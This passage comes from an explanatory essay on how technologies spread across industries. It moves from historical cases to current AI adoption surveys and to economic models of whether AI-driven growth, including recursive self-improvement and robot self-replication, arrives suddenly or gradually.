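where t₀ is the year in which half the firms have adopted. Solving for s gives the logistic curve, which also describes technical performance approaching a ceiling. Here the ceiling is the number of potential users.

The odds of adoption, s / (1 − s), are the number of users per non-user. The share of users levels off as it nears 100%, but the odds keep growing exponentially at the rate r, so they are a better scale than percentages for comparing industries at different stages.

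In an invented example, industry A starts at 1% with r = 0.5. Industry B has the same r but reaches 1% five years later. Industry C starts at the same time as A but has an r of 0.25.

| Year | Industry A | Industry B (starts later) | Industry C (spreads more slowly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% | 11% |
| 15 | 95% | 60% | 30% |
| 20 | 99.6% | 95% | 60% |

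B stays exactly five years behind A, but the gap between them widens from 1 percentage point to 49 and then shrinks to 5. A shrinking gap in percentage points is therefore weak evidence that an industry is catching up. C falls further behind A as it grows, reaching 11% five years after A does and 60% ten years after. For industries with the same r, the delay is the difference in their log odds divided by r.

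The model treats each industry as closed, but a builder can also learn about a program from an architect, which would bring the industries' adoption curves closer together. In 1969, the marketing professor Frank Bass added to the model firms that adopt without contact with users, for example because of advertising. Industries can also have different limits on adoption. If only a fifth of builders have any use for a program, adoption among them will stop at 20%, which could look like a very long delay.

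### Electric motors and computers

Around 1990, economists were puzzled that American companies had bought so many computers while national productivity grew slowly. The economic historian Paul David suggested that such a delay was normal for a general-purpose technology. He based this on the electric dynamo, which factories also took decades to exploit, as Buteau describes in *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*.

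At first, many factories only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. In New England textile mills, the motor turned the same shafts that already drove the looms. Giving each machine its own motor let owners arrange machines in the order of the work, but they had to rebuild the factory to benefit. According to *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005), American productivity growth picked up only after 1915, as separate motors and central power grids spread.

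Jovanovic and Rousseau conclude that manufacturing industries took up electricity at roughly the same time, while computers spread quickly in some industries and slowly in others. They date the start of each era to the year when the technology reached 1% in the median industry. That was 1894 for electricity, measured as a share of factory horsepower, and 1971 for computers and software, measured as a share of the capital stock. By 1975, computers and software made up more than 5% of capital in six of 62 sectors, but some sectors hardly adopted them until after 1985.

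This contrast may come partly from the data, because the electricity figures cover only 15 manufacturing industries while the computer figures cover the whole economy. Including farms, most of which got electricity long after factories did, would probably make electrification look more sequential.

The industries that led in using electricity and computers mostly stayed ahead. The ranking of industries by electricity use in 1889 had a correlation of 0.80 with the ranking in 1954, where 1 would mean no industry had changed places. For computers, the correlation between 1961 and 2001 was 0.56. Jovanovic and Rousseau describe the correlations as higher for computers than for electricity, but their tables don't support this. For years a decade apart, the average correlation is 0.84 for electricity and 0.80 for computers. A stable ranking also doesn't show how long the delays were, since industries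 could keep the same order whether they adopted a month or thirty years apart.

The price of computing fell at least 100 times as fast as the price of electricity, yet computers spread more slowly. One explanation Jovanovic and Rousseau consider is that rapidly falling prices give firms a reason to wait. Suppose a computer costs $10,000, its price falls by 30% a year, and it would save a firm $2,000 a year. Waiting a year costs the firm $2,000 in savings but lowers the price by $3,000, so the firm waits. After two years the price is $4,900, and the firm buys because waiting another year would lower the price by only $1,470.

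A firm that would save $4,000 a year buys immediately, and one that would save $1,000 waits four years. If the price fell by only 5% a year, all three firms would buy immediately. A faster exponential fall in price can therefore spread adoption out over time.

In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg (1998) model economic growth when industries adopt a technology one after another. Each adoption starts a cycle in which resources first go into adapting the technology, which holds back growth, and the benefits arrive later. The economy enters a long period of sustained growth only at the end of the sequence. The model shows how a technology could spread for decades before much of its effect appears in national statistics. However, Helpman and Trajtenberg assume that industries differ in how much they stand to gain, and researchers have to establish those differences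 from data.

### Who gained from computers in the 1990s?

American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s. Output per hour in businesses outside farming grew by 1.35% a year from 1973 to 1995 and by 2.67% a year from 1995 to 2000. Economists disagreed about whether the gains came from the industries that made computers or from those that used them.

In *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, Stiroh (2001) compared productivity growth in 61 industries before and after 1995 and found that it sped up in 38. He then calculated how much of the national acceleration came from the two industries that produced information technology (IT), the 26 that used it intensively, and the 33 others.

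| Group | Industries | Contribution (percentage points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| IT producers | 2 | 0.16 |
| Intensive IT users | 26 | 0.66 |
| All others | 33 | 0.08 |

IT-using industries contributed about three-quarters of the total, although each IT-producing industry contributed about three times as much as the average IT-using industry. Stiroh (2001) notes in *Is IT Driving the U.S. Productivity Revival?* that wholesale and retail trade were among the industries that had invested heavily in IT.

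The economist Robert Gordon disagreed. Outside durable goods manufacturing, he found an acceleration of 0.86 percentage points. He attributed 0.63 of this to the economic boom, 0.14 to changes in how statisticians measured prices and 0.05 to better-qualified workers. This left only 0.04 for a lasting improvement, despite enormous investment in computers.

Stiroh replied that a boom should have raised productivity regardless of how much IT an industry used, whereas productivity accelerated by 1.4 percentage points more in industries where IT made up a large share of capital. His objection is reasonable, but his evidence is weaker than that difference suggests. The difference was no longer statistically significant when he left out four unusual industries, two that made IT and two in finance. When he ranked industries by IT per worker instead, productivity had not accelerated significantly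 more among the heavy users than among the rest, because it was already growing faster among the heavy users before 1995. The stock market boom may also have raised measured productivity in the financial industries, since statisticians measured brokers' output partly by their commissions and trading.

Stiroh's results on timing are more convincing. Industries that accumulated IT quickly in the early 1990s tended to have faster productivity growth later in the decade, even after he accounted for their earlier growth and other investments. Another study of American industries, *Information and communications technology as a general-purpose technology*, also finds evidence of a long lag between investment and gains, and suggests that productivity can fall at first while firms reorganise. All industries could buy computers at the same rapidly falling prices, but each industry's gains depended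 on when and how much it had invested.

### Yeast or mushrooms?

In 1998, the economist Arnold Harberger offered a more general way to ask whether industries grow together. He compared growth that raises all industries evenly, for example because everyone benefits from a growing stock of knowledge, to yeast, and growth that occurs in a few industries for reasons specific to them to mushrooms.

Harberger looked at how much each industry had cut its real costs, meaning the labour, capital and other inputs it needed for the same output. Wirkierman explains how to plot the results. Industries are ordered from the largest percentage reduction to the smallest, with their cumulative share of the economy on the horizontal axis and their cumulative contribution to total cost reduction on the vertical axis. Even, yeast-like growth would produce a nearly straight line, and uneven, mushroom-like growth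 would produce a curve that rises steeply and then flattens or falls.

For example, suppose costs fall by 1% overall in an economy of ten equally large industries. If every industry cuts its costs by 1%, the curve is a straight line. If instead two industries cut their costs by 6%, six don't change and costs rise by 1% in the other two, the curve reaches 1.2% after a fifth of the economy, because the first two industries contribute 120% of the national gain. It stays there until four-fifths of the economy, then falls back to 1%.

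In Harberger's data, a small number of industries contributed most of the gains, a pattern he likened to mushrooms. He concluded that causes specific to firms and industries mattered much more than any general increase in knowledge. Baily (2023) finds a similar pattern in more recent American data, where a few industries, notably high-tech manufacturing, contribute a lot to overall growth.

*Yeast vs. Mushrooms* argues that this conclusion doesn't follow from the diagram. If industries differ in how strongly they respond to advances made elsewhere, a single broad cause can produce very unequal gains. Cheaper computing is an obvious candidate, because industries spend very different shares of their budgets on computing. Stiroh's results are ambiguous in the same way, because a majority of industries improved in the same years but heavy users of one technology supplied most of the gain.

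The result can also depend on the length of the period studied. Suppose that industries A and B in the earlier table are equally large, and that each percentage point of adoption cuts their costs by the same amount. Between years 5 and 10, A makes 83% of the gains, which looks like mushroom growth. Over all 20 years, the two gain almost equally. If industries take turns, a study that covers only a few years will find mushroom growth even if they all eventually benefit equally.

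### AI use by industry

The best American evidence on AI comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, split into six groups, in which each business answers every 12 weeks for a year. About 20,000 businesses responded to each biweekly round in late 2025.

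*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys. At the end of 2025, 18% of firms used AI. In November, 41% of workers said they used generative AI at work, and a survey of executives suggested that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI.

These figures can all be right because they measure different things. Imagine nine firms with ten employees each and one with 910. If only the large firm uses AI, 10% of firms have adopted it, but 91% of employees work at a firm that has. If 45% of the large firm's staff use AI, then 41% of all workers use it. Firm sizes in America are similarly uneven, and 95% of firms employ fewer than 50 people. Executives may also exaggerate their firms' use of AI because they feel pressure to appear efficient.

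The table combines Allen's figures with those from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The manufacturing figures follow from the growth rates and percentage-point changes that Allen reports.

| Industry | Firms using AI, end of 2025 | Firms using AI, May 2026 | Workers using generative AI, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | No figure | 39.7% | No figure |
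| Professional services | 33% | No figure | 62% |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 33.9% | 63% |
| Manufacturing | 12% | No figure | 40% |
| Retail | No figure | 14% | No figure |
| All industries | 18% | 19.8% | 41% |

The leading industries work mainly with text and numbers, which language models handle well. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* places construction, transport and agriculture near the bottom for AI use. It also reports that firms with no plans to adopt AI most often say it is not applicable to their business. These firms may not know what AI can do, which is the second most common reason given. But if many of them are right, AI use has a much lower limit in some industries than in others, and those industries will never catch up.

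### Are the gaps closing?

The Census Bureau changed its question about AI use, which makes this hard to judge. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about AI "in any of its business functions". A furniture maker that uses AI only to write advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

Reported AI use jumped from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from 5% to 12% in manufacturing. Professional firms went from almost five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI to less than three times as likely. Most of the change came from the wording, so joining the two series would make manufacturers appear to be catching up rapidly.

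In the old series, AI use grew faster in finance, one of the leading industries, than among firms overall. It rose from about 7% to 17% in finance in the year to September 2025, and from about 6% to 10% among all firms. The odds of adoption grew 2.5-fold in finance and less than twofold overall.

In the survey of workers, use grew fastest in manufacturing, by 58% in a year against about 30% in finance. Manufacturing started at 25% and finance at around 48%, so both gained about 14 or 15 percentage points. The odds of use roughly doubled in manufacturing and grew about 1.8-fold in finance. If finance had followed a logistic curve at its latest rate, it would have passed manufacturing's present level a little over a year and a half earlier. By this calculation, manufacturing's lag behind finance shrank by perhaps a month or two during the year, which is probably too little to distinguish from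 survey error.

In 2026, the Census Bureau found no statistically significant change in AI use within industries between December and May, though use increased among firms with at least 20 employees. Firms' plans give little sign that industries with lower use will catch up. In finance, 39% of firms expect to be using AI within six months, compared with 17% in retail. That would raise the odds that a firm uses AI by about a quarter in both industries. Such plans proved accurate for the first half of 2025, at least for all firms combined.

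On this evidence, industries are adopting AI in overlapping waves during the same years. Manufacturing workers remain roughly a year and a half behind finance workers, and the order of industries has hardly changed. The delays are much shorter than the gap between sectors that adopted computers before 1975 and sectors that did so only after 1985.

### AI in research papers

Adoption in research has apparently moved much faster. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 4% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026 and 25% in August. The odds of a preprint acknowledging AI use therefore grew eightfold in four months, compared with 2.5-fold growth in the odds of adoption in a year for finance firms. In biology, Epoch AI found that 17% of preprints acknowledged using a language model, nearly the same share as acknowledged using specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts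 the shapes of proteins.

These percentages depend on how willing researchers are to admit using AI. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI use* (2026) describes a study of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, of which only 76 disclosed using AI writing tools. Of the papers in which the researchers suspected such use, only one in 40 disclosed it. Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) refers to papers published in December. Those signs can reflect light editing, but a figure this high makes it hard to treat acknowledgements as a count of users.

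Mathematicians may also have changed how readily they disclose their use of AI during the same months. The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, discusses the Leiden Declaration, which calls for full disclosure. It also reports that the preprint server arXiv threatens authors with a one-year ban if a paper clearly contains AI output that they never checked. The declaration would encourage acknowledgements, while fear of a ban could encourage or discourage them. Some of the sixfold rise probably reflects greater use of AI, because AI was also getting much better at mathematics, but the preprints alone can't show how much of the rise that explains.

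Which field is ahead also depends on what people use AI for. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the use of AI for writing by looking for words that language models favour in 1.1 million papers from 2020 to September 2024. Computer science led, and mathematics was well behind. Mathematicians may have had little need for help with prose and adopted AI once it could help with proofs. If so, adoption is sequential across uses as well as across fields.

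### Any use and deep use

Surveys of AI adoption usually count a firm as a user no matter how much it uses AI. The Census Bureau's AI supplement, which ran from November 2025 to February 2026, asked about use in 15 business functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three functions or fewer, most commonly in sales and marketing. Since 18% of firms used AI, only about 8% of all firms used it in four or more functions.

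In information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% of very large firms used AI, so some companies are far ahead of their industries. Industries also differ in how they use AI. Among firms whose employees used generative AI, 34% in the information sector and 24% in professional services used it for coding, which was relatively rare elsewhere.

Few firms seem to have reorganized their work around AI, the equivalent of rebuilding the factory. In North Carolina, where AI use is close to the national average, most firms that use AI had made no operational changes to support it. Nationally, only 10% of firms using AI had replaced an employee's task with it.

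Daily use of generative AI lags well behind adoption. In November 2025, 12% of workers had used it every day in the previous week, while 41% had used it at all. Both figures had grown by a little over 30% in a year, so daily users remained 29% of all users. If daily use kept growing at that rate, it would take between four and five years to reach 41%. That is much longer than the delay between finance and manufacturing, though a single year of growth is weak evidence for such a forecast.

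The same difference appears in research. In August, only 6% of mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution, about a quarter of those that acknowledged AI.

In some places, the depth of AI use is growing very fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. A survey of whether companies use AI would not show this growth, because OpenAI would have counted as a user from the start. Allen points out that heavy use in a few areas such as software engineering might be enough to justify the investment in AI. Companies could then fill their data centres with work from a few industries while most others barely changed how they operate.

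## What does the pattern of growth imply for when transformative change comes?

If companies do fill their data centres with work from a few industries, the rest of the economy could still hold back transformative change, meaning economic and social change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The argument that such change will come early is that computing capacity keeps growing exponentially, which makes AI more capable. On this view, AI's abilities then pass useful thresholds in many industries within a few years of each other, and output rises across the economy.

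Kurzweil accepts every step. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, he also assumed that incomes grow mainly because technology makes workers more productive. In 2005, he expected growth to turn his generation's mountain of debt into "a molehill by 2040".

Others accept only part of the argument. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, agrees that computing has improved very quickly but doubts that output must follow. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect machines to take over more and more tasks, but one after another rather than all at once.

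Some writers expect fast change without assuming both that computing capacity will keep growing and that industries will change simultaneously. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI would speed up technological progress enormously even if computing capacity soon stopped growing. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect AI to transform cognitive work first and physical industry later.

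### Growth in one input or in all of them

Much of this disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Suppose output Y needs two inputs with equal weights, computing (A) and everything else (B), and both start at 1. A standard production function with a constant elasticity σ is

Y = (½ × A^ρ + ½ × B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

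If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 2 / (1/A + 1/B). As A grows without limit, 1/A shrinks to zero and output approaches 2, so even unlimited computing can at most double output. If σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(A × B), and a hundredfold increase in computing raises output tenfold.

| Growth in inputs | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing tenfold, the rest unchanged | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
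| Computing hundredfold, the rest unchanged | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Computing without limit, the rest unchanged | 2 | No limit | No limit |
| Both tenfold | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When both inputs grow tenfold, output grows tenfold whatever the elasticity. Parallel growth in all the inputs therefore makes the dispute about substitution irrelevant, while growth in computing alone makes it decisive. (Amdahl's law gives the same kind of limit for the time a job takes.)

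At any moment, output grows at the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of total cost. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, computing's share falls from 50% to 9% once computing has grown tenfold, and to 1% once it has grown a hundredfold. With an elasticity of 2, its share rises to 76% and then 91%. Depending on the elasticity, steady exponential growth in computing can therefore speed up economic growth or gradually stop affecting it.

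Whether industries cross their thresholds together or one at a time matters for the same reason. Imagine an economy with ten equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, in which AI raises the output of each task 100-fold once it passes that task's threshold. If AI passes all ten thresholds in the first year, total output rises 100-fold that year. If it passes one a year, output has only doubled after five years and is nine times its original level after nine, then reaches 100 times in the tenth. Most of the gain comes with the last task, so the modest growth of the first five years is a poor guide to the eventual increase.

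### Weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) connects this limit to "Baumol's cost disease". When factories become more productive, their products get cheaper and their workers' wages rise. Hospitals must then pay nurses more to keep them, even if each nurse cares for no more patients than before. Slow-improving services therefore take up a growing share of spending, and growth depends increasingly on what is essential but hard to improve. Aghion and colleagues present this as part of a research agenda and do not use it to predict when transformative change will come.

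Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links" and calculate how much they would limit the gains from AI. If AI made a group of tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where s is the group's original share of costs. With s and σ both at one half, this gives the doubling in the table. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity were 0.5, and by less than 1% at the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer.

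They also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by 19% (they give 18%). This seems remarkably little for free cognitive labour. The gain is this small partly because the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If those workers instead moved into the remaining jobs, doubling the labour there, and were as productive as the people already doing them, the same production function implies that output would rise by about 48%, which is still far from a transformation.

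Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that each person's desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive.

For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti model a loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. In the slower of their two versions, which they fit to the history of American private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

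In the faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% in 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, which means only that the model no longer describes a possible economy at that point. If some essential tasks always require people, growth instead eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. The starting growth rate is about twice the current American rate, so the economy is not now on this path.

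These dates depend on some fragile measurements. To measure how quickly automation has spread, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate what share of each was automated at different dates. They conclude that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation spread half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They call the draft preliminary and warn that its numbers may change.

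*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI companies' large ones to this view of bottlenecks. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's response to Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. The objection is serious because the model bases the future pace of automation on its past pace, and AI may be able to learn new tasks much faster than earlier machines could. But the weak links would still limit growth, and to reach 30%, AI would have to take over nearly all of them within about 14 years, including those that require manual work as well as reasoning.

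Weak links may also mean that AI causes harm before it speeds up growth. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damaging a single link can do a lot of harm. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before AI was good enough at everything else to speed up the economy. Forecasts of when growth will speed up are therefore poor guides to when AI will become dangerous.

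### Looking for a singularity in economic data

Nordhaus asks whether existing statistics show signs of an approaching "singularity", which he defines as growth that keeps accelerating without limit. He estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. In his model, this decline leads to a singularity only if information can easily replace other inputs in production (an elasticity of substitution above 1). If it can't, further improvements in computing eventually stop mattering to the economy.

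Nordhaus looked first at what people buy. If cheaper information could take over the economy through consumer demand, people would spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest. He compared prices and spending for 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012 and found that people buy more of a good when it gets cheaper, but not enough to keep its share of spending from falling.

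His tests of production check whether the economy is changing as it would if a singularity were approaching. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists some of them. Productivity growth should be speeding up, but it had been slowing. The share of income that goes to owners of capital, such as machines and software, should be rising towards 100%.

Nordhaus concludes that the singularity is not near but does not name a year. The forum post interprets this as "not before 2100". A commenter on the post counts seven tests, of which five fail and two suggest a singularity more than a century away.

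Jones and Tonetti's figures for American business imply a similarly distant date. Capital's share of income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. If it kept rising by the same number of percentage points a year, it would reach 100% in about 150 years. This projection is very weak evidence because it uses only two data points and the share may not rise steadily.

*Failed Singularity Model*, by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a simulation by Nordhaus in which economic growth accelerates, but slowly at first. Technology that makes capital more productive improves by a constant 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth accelerates because capital slowly takes a larger share of income. If the elasticity is high enough, a constant rate of innovation is enough for a singularity. In an earlier version of Nordhaus's paper, the data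 contradicted four of the model's six predictions.

But the tests could miss a different kind of singularity. In the faster version of Jones and Tonetti's model, capital's share can settle at about 37% while growth explodes, because machines keep taking over new tasks as they get better at the old ones. In the slower version, futures with and without an eventual explosion are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Nordhaus's results are good evidence that cheaper computing had not started a singularity by the 2010s, but much weaker evidence about AI that can do tasks earlier computers couldn't.

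### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an argument for delay that does not depend on the value of the elasticity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products from them and getting people to adopt those products. They expect adoption to take decades, because organisations change slowly even when technology changes quickly. The long delays in adopting electric motors and computers support this prediction, as does the gap between the number of firms that have tried AI and the number that have reorganised around it.

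The best reply is that AI companies can use their own models to do research as soon as the models are good enough, without waiting for industries such as healthcare or construction to change. If AI research then sped up enough, better models might work in existing organisations with much less adaptation than today's models require.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce as much technological progress in ten years as people would otherwise make in a hundred. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a summary from Forethought, which published their paper, adds that this period may well begin before 2030. It estimates that the amount of cognitive work AI can do is growing more than twentyfold a year.

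At that rate, the starting level hardly matters. If AI now did a thousandth as much research as people do, it would catch up in 2.3 years. At a millionth, it would take twice as long. MacAskill and Moorhouse think their conclusion holds even if computing stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly, provided that AI can substitute for human researchers. The date therefore depends on when AI can do so, which we can't tell from the growth rate alone.

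In this scenario, many technologies arrive close together because they all depend on research, rather than because their own industries were growing in parallel. But research needs more than thought. Drug trials take time, and physicists need a collider before they can analyse its collisions.

The weak-link formula gives how large a share of research AI would have to take over to make research ten times as fast. Suppose progress is proportional to research output, and AI makes the cognitive part of research infinitely productive while leaving everything else unchanged. That part would then need to be at least 54% of research costs at an elasticity of 0.75, 90% at 0.5, and 99.5% at 0.3. Mathematics might meet even the 99.5% threshold, but drug development probably wouldn't.

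These limits would loosen if AI researchers found ways to replace experiments with simulation, or if they ran far better experiments. They could then learn more from the same laboratories, and the elasticity would be higher than past research suggests. Even so, based on the calculation, a century of progress in every field at once is much less likely than a century of progress in some fields and a decade or two in others.

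### Does AI research speed itself up?

Faster AI research would bring all of these possibilities closer. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether this speedup could become self-sustaining, so that progress would keep accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or the supply of chips. In the loop they study, better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing, more able AI helps researchers more, and the researchers then find better algorithms. However, each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, which works against the loop.

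They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By their estimates, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, so each doubling of efficiency has required a doubling of effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if 4.5 extra points make AI useful enough to roughly double research effort, or about 15% more effort per point.

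The observed gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. A doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by only 47%, and progress would slow unless companies kept adding people and chips.

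Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

However, the 15% threshold is also uncertain. In one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, algorithms for the whole process of building a model improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort had still only tripled, each doubling of efficiency would need just 39% more effort, and Anthropic's fourfold gain would be enough to sustain the loop. A twofold gain would still be too small, raising effort by about 22%. On these figures, AI research is probably not yet accelerating itself, but the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

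The benefit that researchers get from AI is also rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. In another comparison from Anthropic, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Neither result directly measures research productivity. A company might use a hundred times as much AI without doing a hundred times as much research, and researchers still have to run an experiment to test a good decision.

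If the loop did become self-sustaining, it might produce only a temporary burst of progress, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". By Amdahl's law, if two steps each account for half the computation used to train a model and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Some improvements also have a limit. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's possible speed, better code can at most double that speed.

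Training compute may also limit the loop. Some algorithms work well only in very large models, so automated research might produce better methods that are of little use until someone builds enough chips to train those models.

The loop could also fail to improve the abilities that an economic transformation needs. Skill at programming and other work that is easy to check may be enough to improve algorithms, while skills such as nursing or negotiating lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could produce remarkable mathematics while the weak links still held back GDP. However, a narrow system might discover a new way of learning that improved its other abilities.

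*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows why the speed of progress isn't enough to tell whether AI improvement has become self-sustaining. In its model, AI can improve rapidly without a self-sustaining loop because research is very productive, and a loop can start before progress visibly accelerates. If companies share their improvements, progress can become self-sustaining across the industry even though it wouldn't be within any one company. A calculation for Anthropic alone might therefore miss part of the feedback.

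Cunningham and colleagues give no date for self-sustaining acceleration, but they cite forecasts of related events. In August 2025, experts gave a 20% chance, and skilled forecasters an 8% chance, that growth in effective compute (computing multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because AI could build its successor without human help and still make slower progress each year if good ideas became harder to find faster than AI became better at finding them.

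### Software first, factories later

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate cognitive work before physical work because there is more data on cognitive work, which is also less varied and avoids real-world friction. They also expect change in software to be faster once it begins. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends, whereas making millions of robots takes years.

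In the first stage of Davidson and Hadshar's scenario, AI directs human workers. It could coach each worker through a camera and headset, and reorganise whole factories. They estimate that output per worker might double, better organisation might triple output, and people leaving office jobs might double the number of manual workers. Together these would raise physical output roughly tenfold.

In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. This would remove the limit on the slower-growing input in the production function. Computing and everything else could then grow together, and output would grow with them. Even if robot technology never improved, the number of robots could keep growing exponentially, since twice as many robots could build twice as many new ones in the same time. There is no comparable gain when an AI program copies itself onto a fixed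 number of chips. This may be one reason Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, describes the case for self-improvement as stronger for physical industry than for software.

The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that self-replicating robots would start with a doubling time of about a year. They also expect robots to get cheaper with experience, as other products do, so that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

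Their assumptions imply very rapid change. If the growth rate doubles each time the stock of robots doubles, the doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on, until the stock doubles every week within two years. If the stock must double five times for the growth rate to double, it reaches weekly doubling within eight years. But that slower path would require nearly 400 million times as many robots as at the start, so energy or materials could run short first. Davidson and Hadshar think world energy use could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold.

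In a final stage, atomic-scale machines would do the building, and the stock of machines might double in days. Davidson and Hadshar support this by analogy with fruit flies, whose populations can double that fast, but they acknowledge that fruit flies may be too simple to rebuild an economy.

The weakest part of this scenario is the assumption that AI has already solved robotics and can replace every human job in the supply chain. If robots could build everything except one component, and people took six years to double its production, the robot population would also double only every six years. Davidson and Hadshar answer that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. But no past economy has had to find substitutes within weeks. They call their work a rough research note and give an order of events but no calendar date.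 If they are right, the full economic effect of AI would come years after the software that made it possible.

### A new mode of growth

Hanson describes a third pattern, in which long periods of steady exponential growth follow one another. He treats economic history as a sequence of "modes" (hunting, farming and industry), each of which grew much faster than the one before. On this view, a new mode could replace industrial growth without the old industries speeding up.

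An invented example shows how abrupt such a change could be. Suppose an economy grows by 3% a year, and a new sector a thousandth of its size doubles every year. Total growth is 3.1% at first and 5.6% after five years, which could look like an ordinary boom. After ten years it is 45%, even though the old economy and the new sector have each grown at a constant rate. The example has no weak links, because it assumes that the new sector's output simply adds to the rest. If the new sector depended on materials from the old economy, growth would rise much less.

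Two earlier transitions between modes are too few to show when a third would come, though they do show that growth can change by far more than any recent trend suggests. The historical record may not even show distinct modes. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) compares the size of the world economy with its doubling time and finds the industrial revolution almost exactly on the earlier trend. Growth may therefore have sped up gradually as the economy expanded, without a sudden switch from farming to industry. AI Impacts calls this analysis very crude and says it has not investigated the question further.
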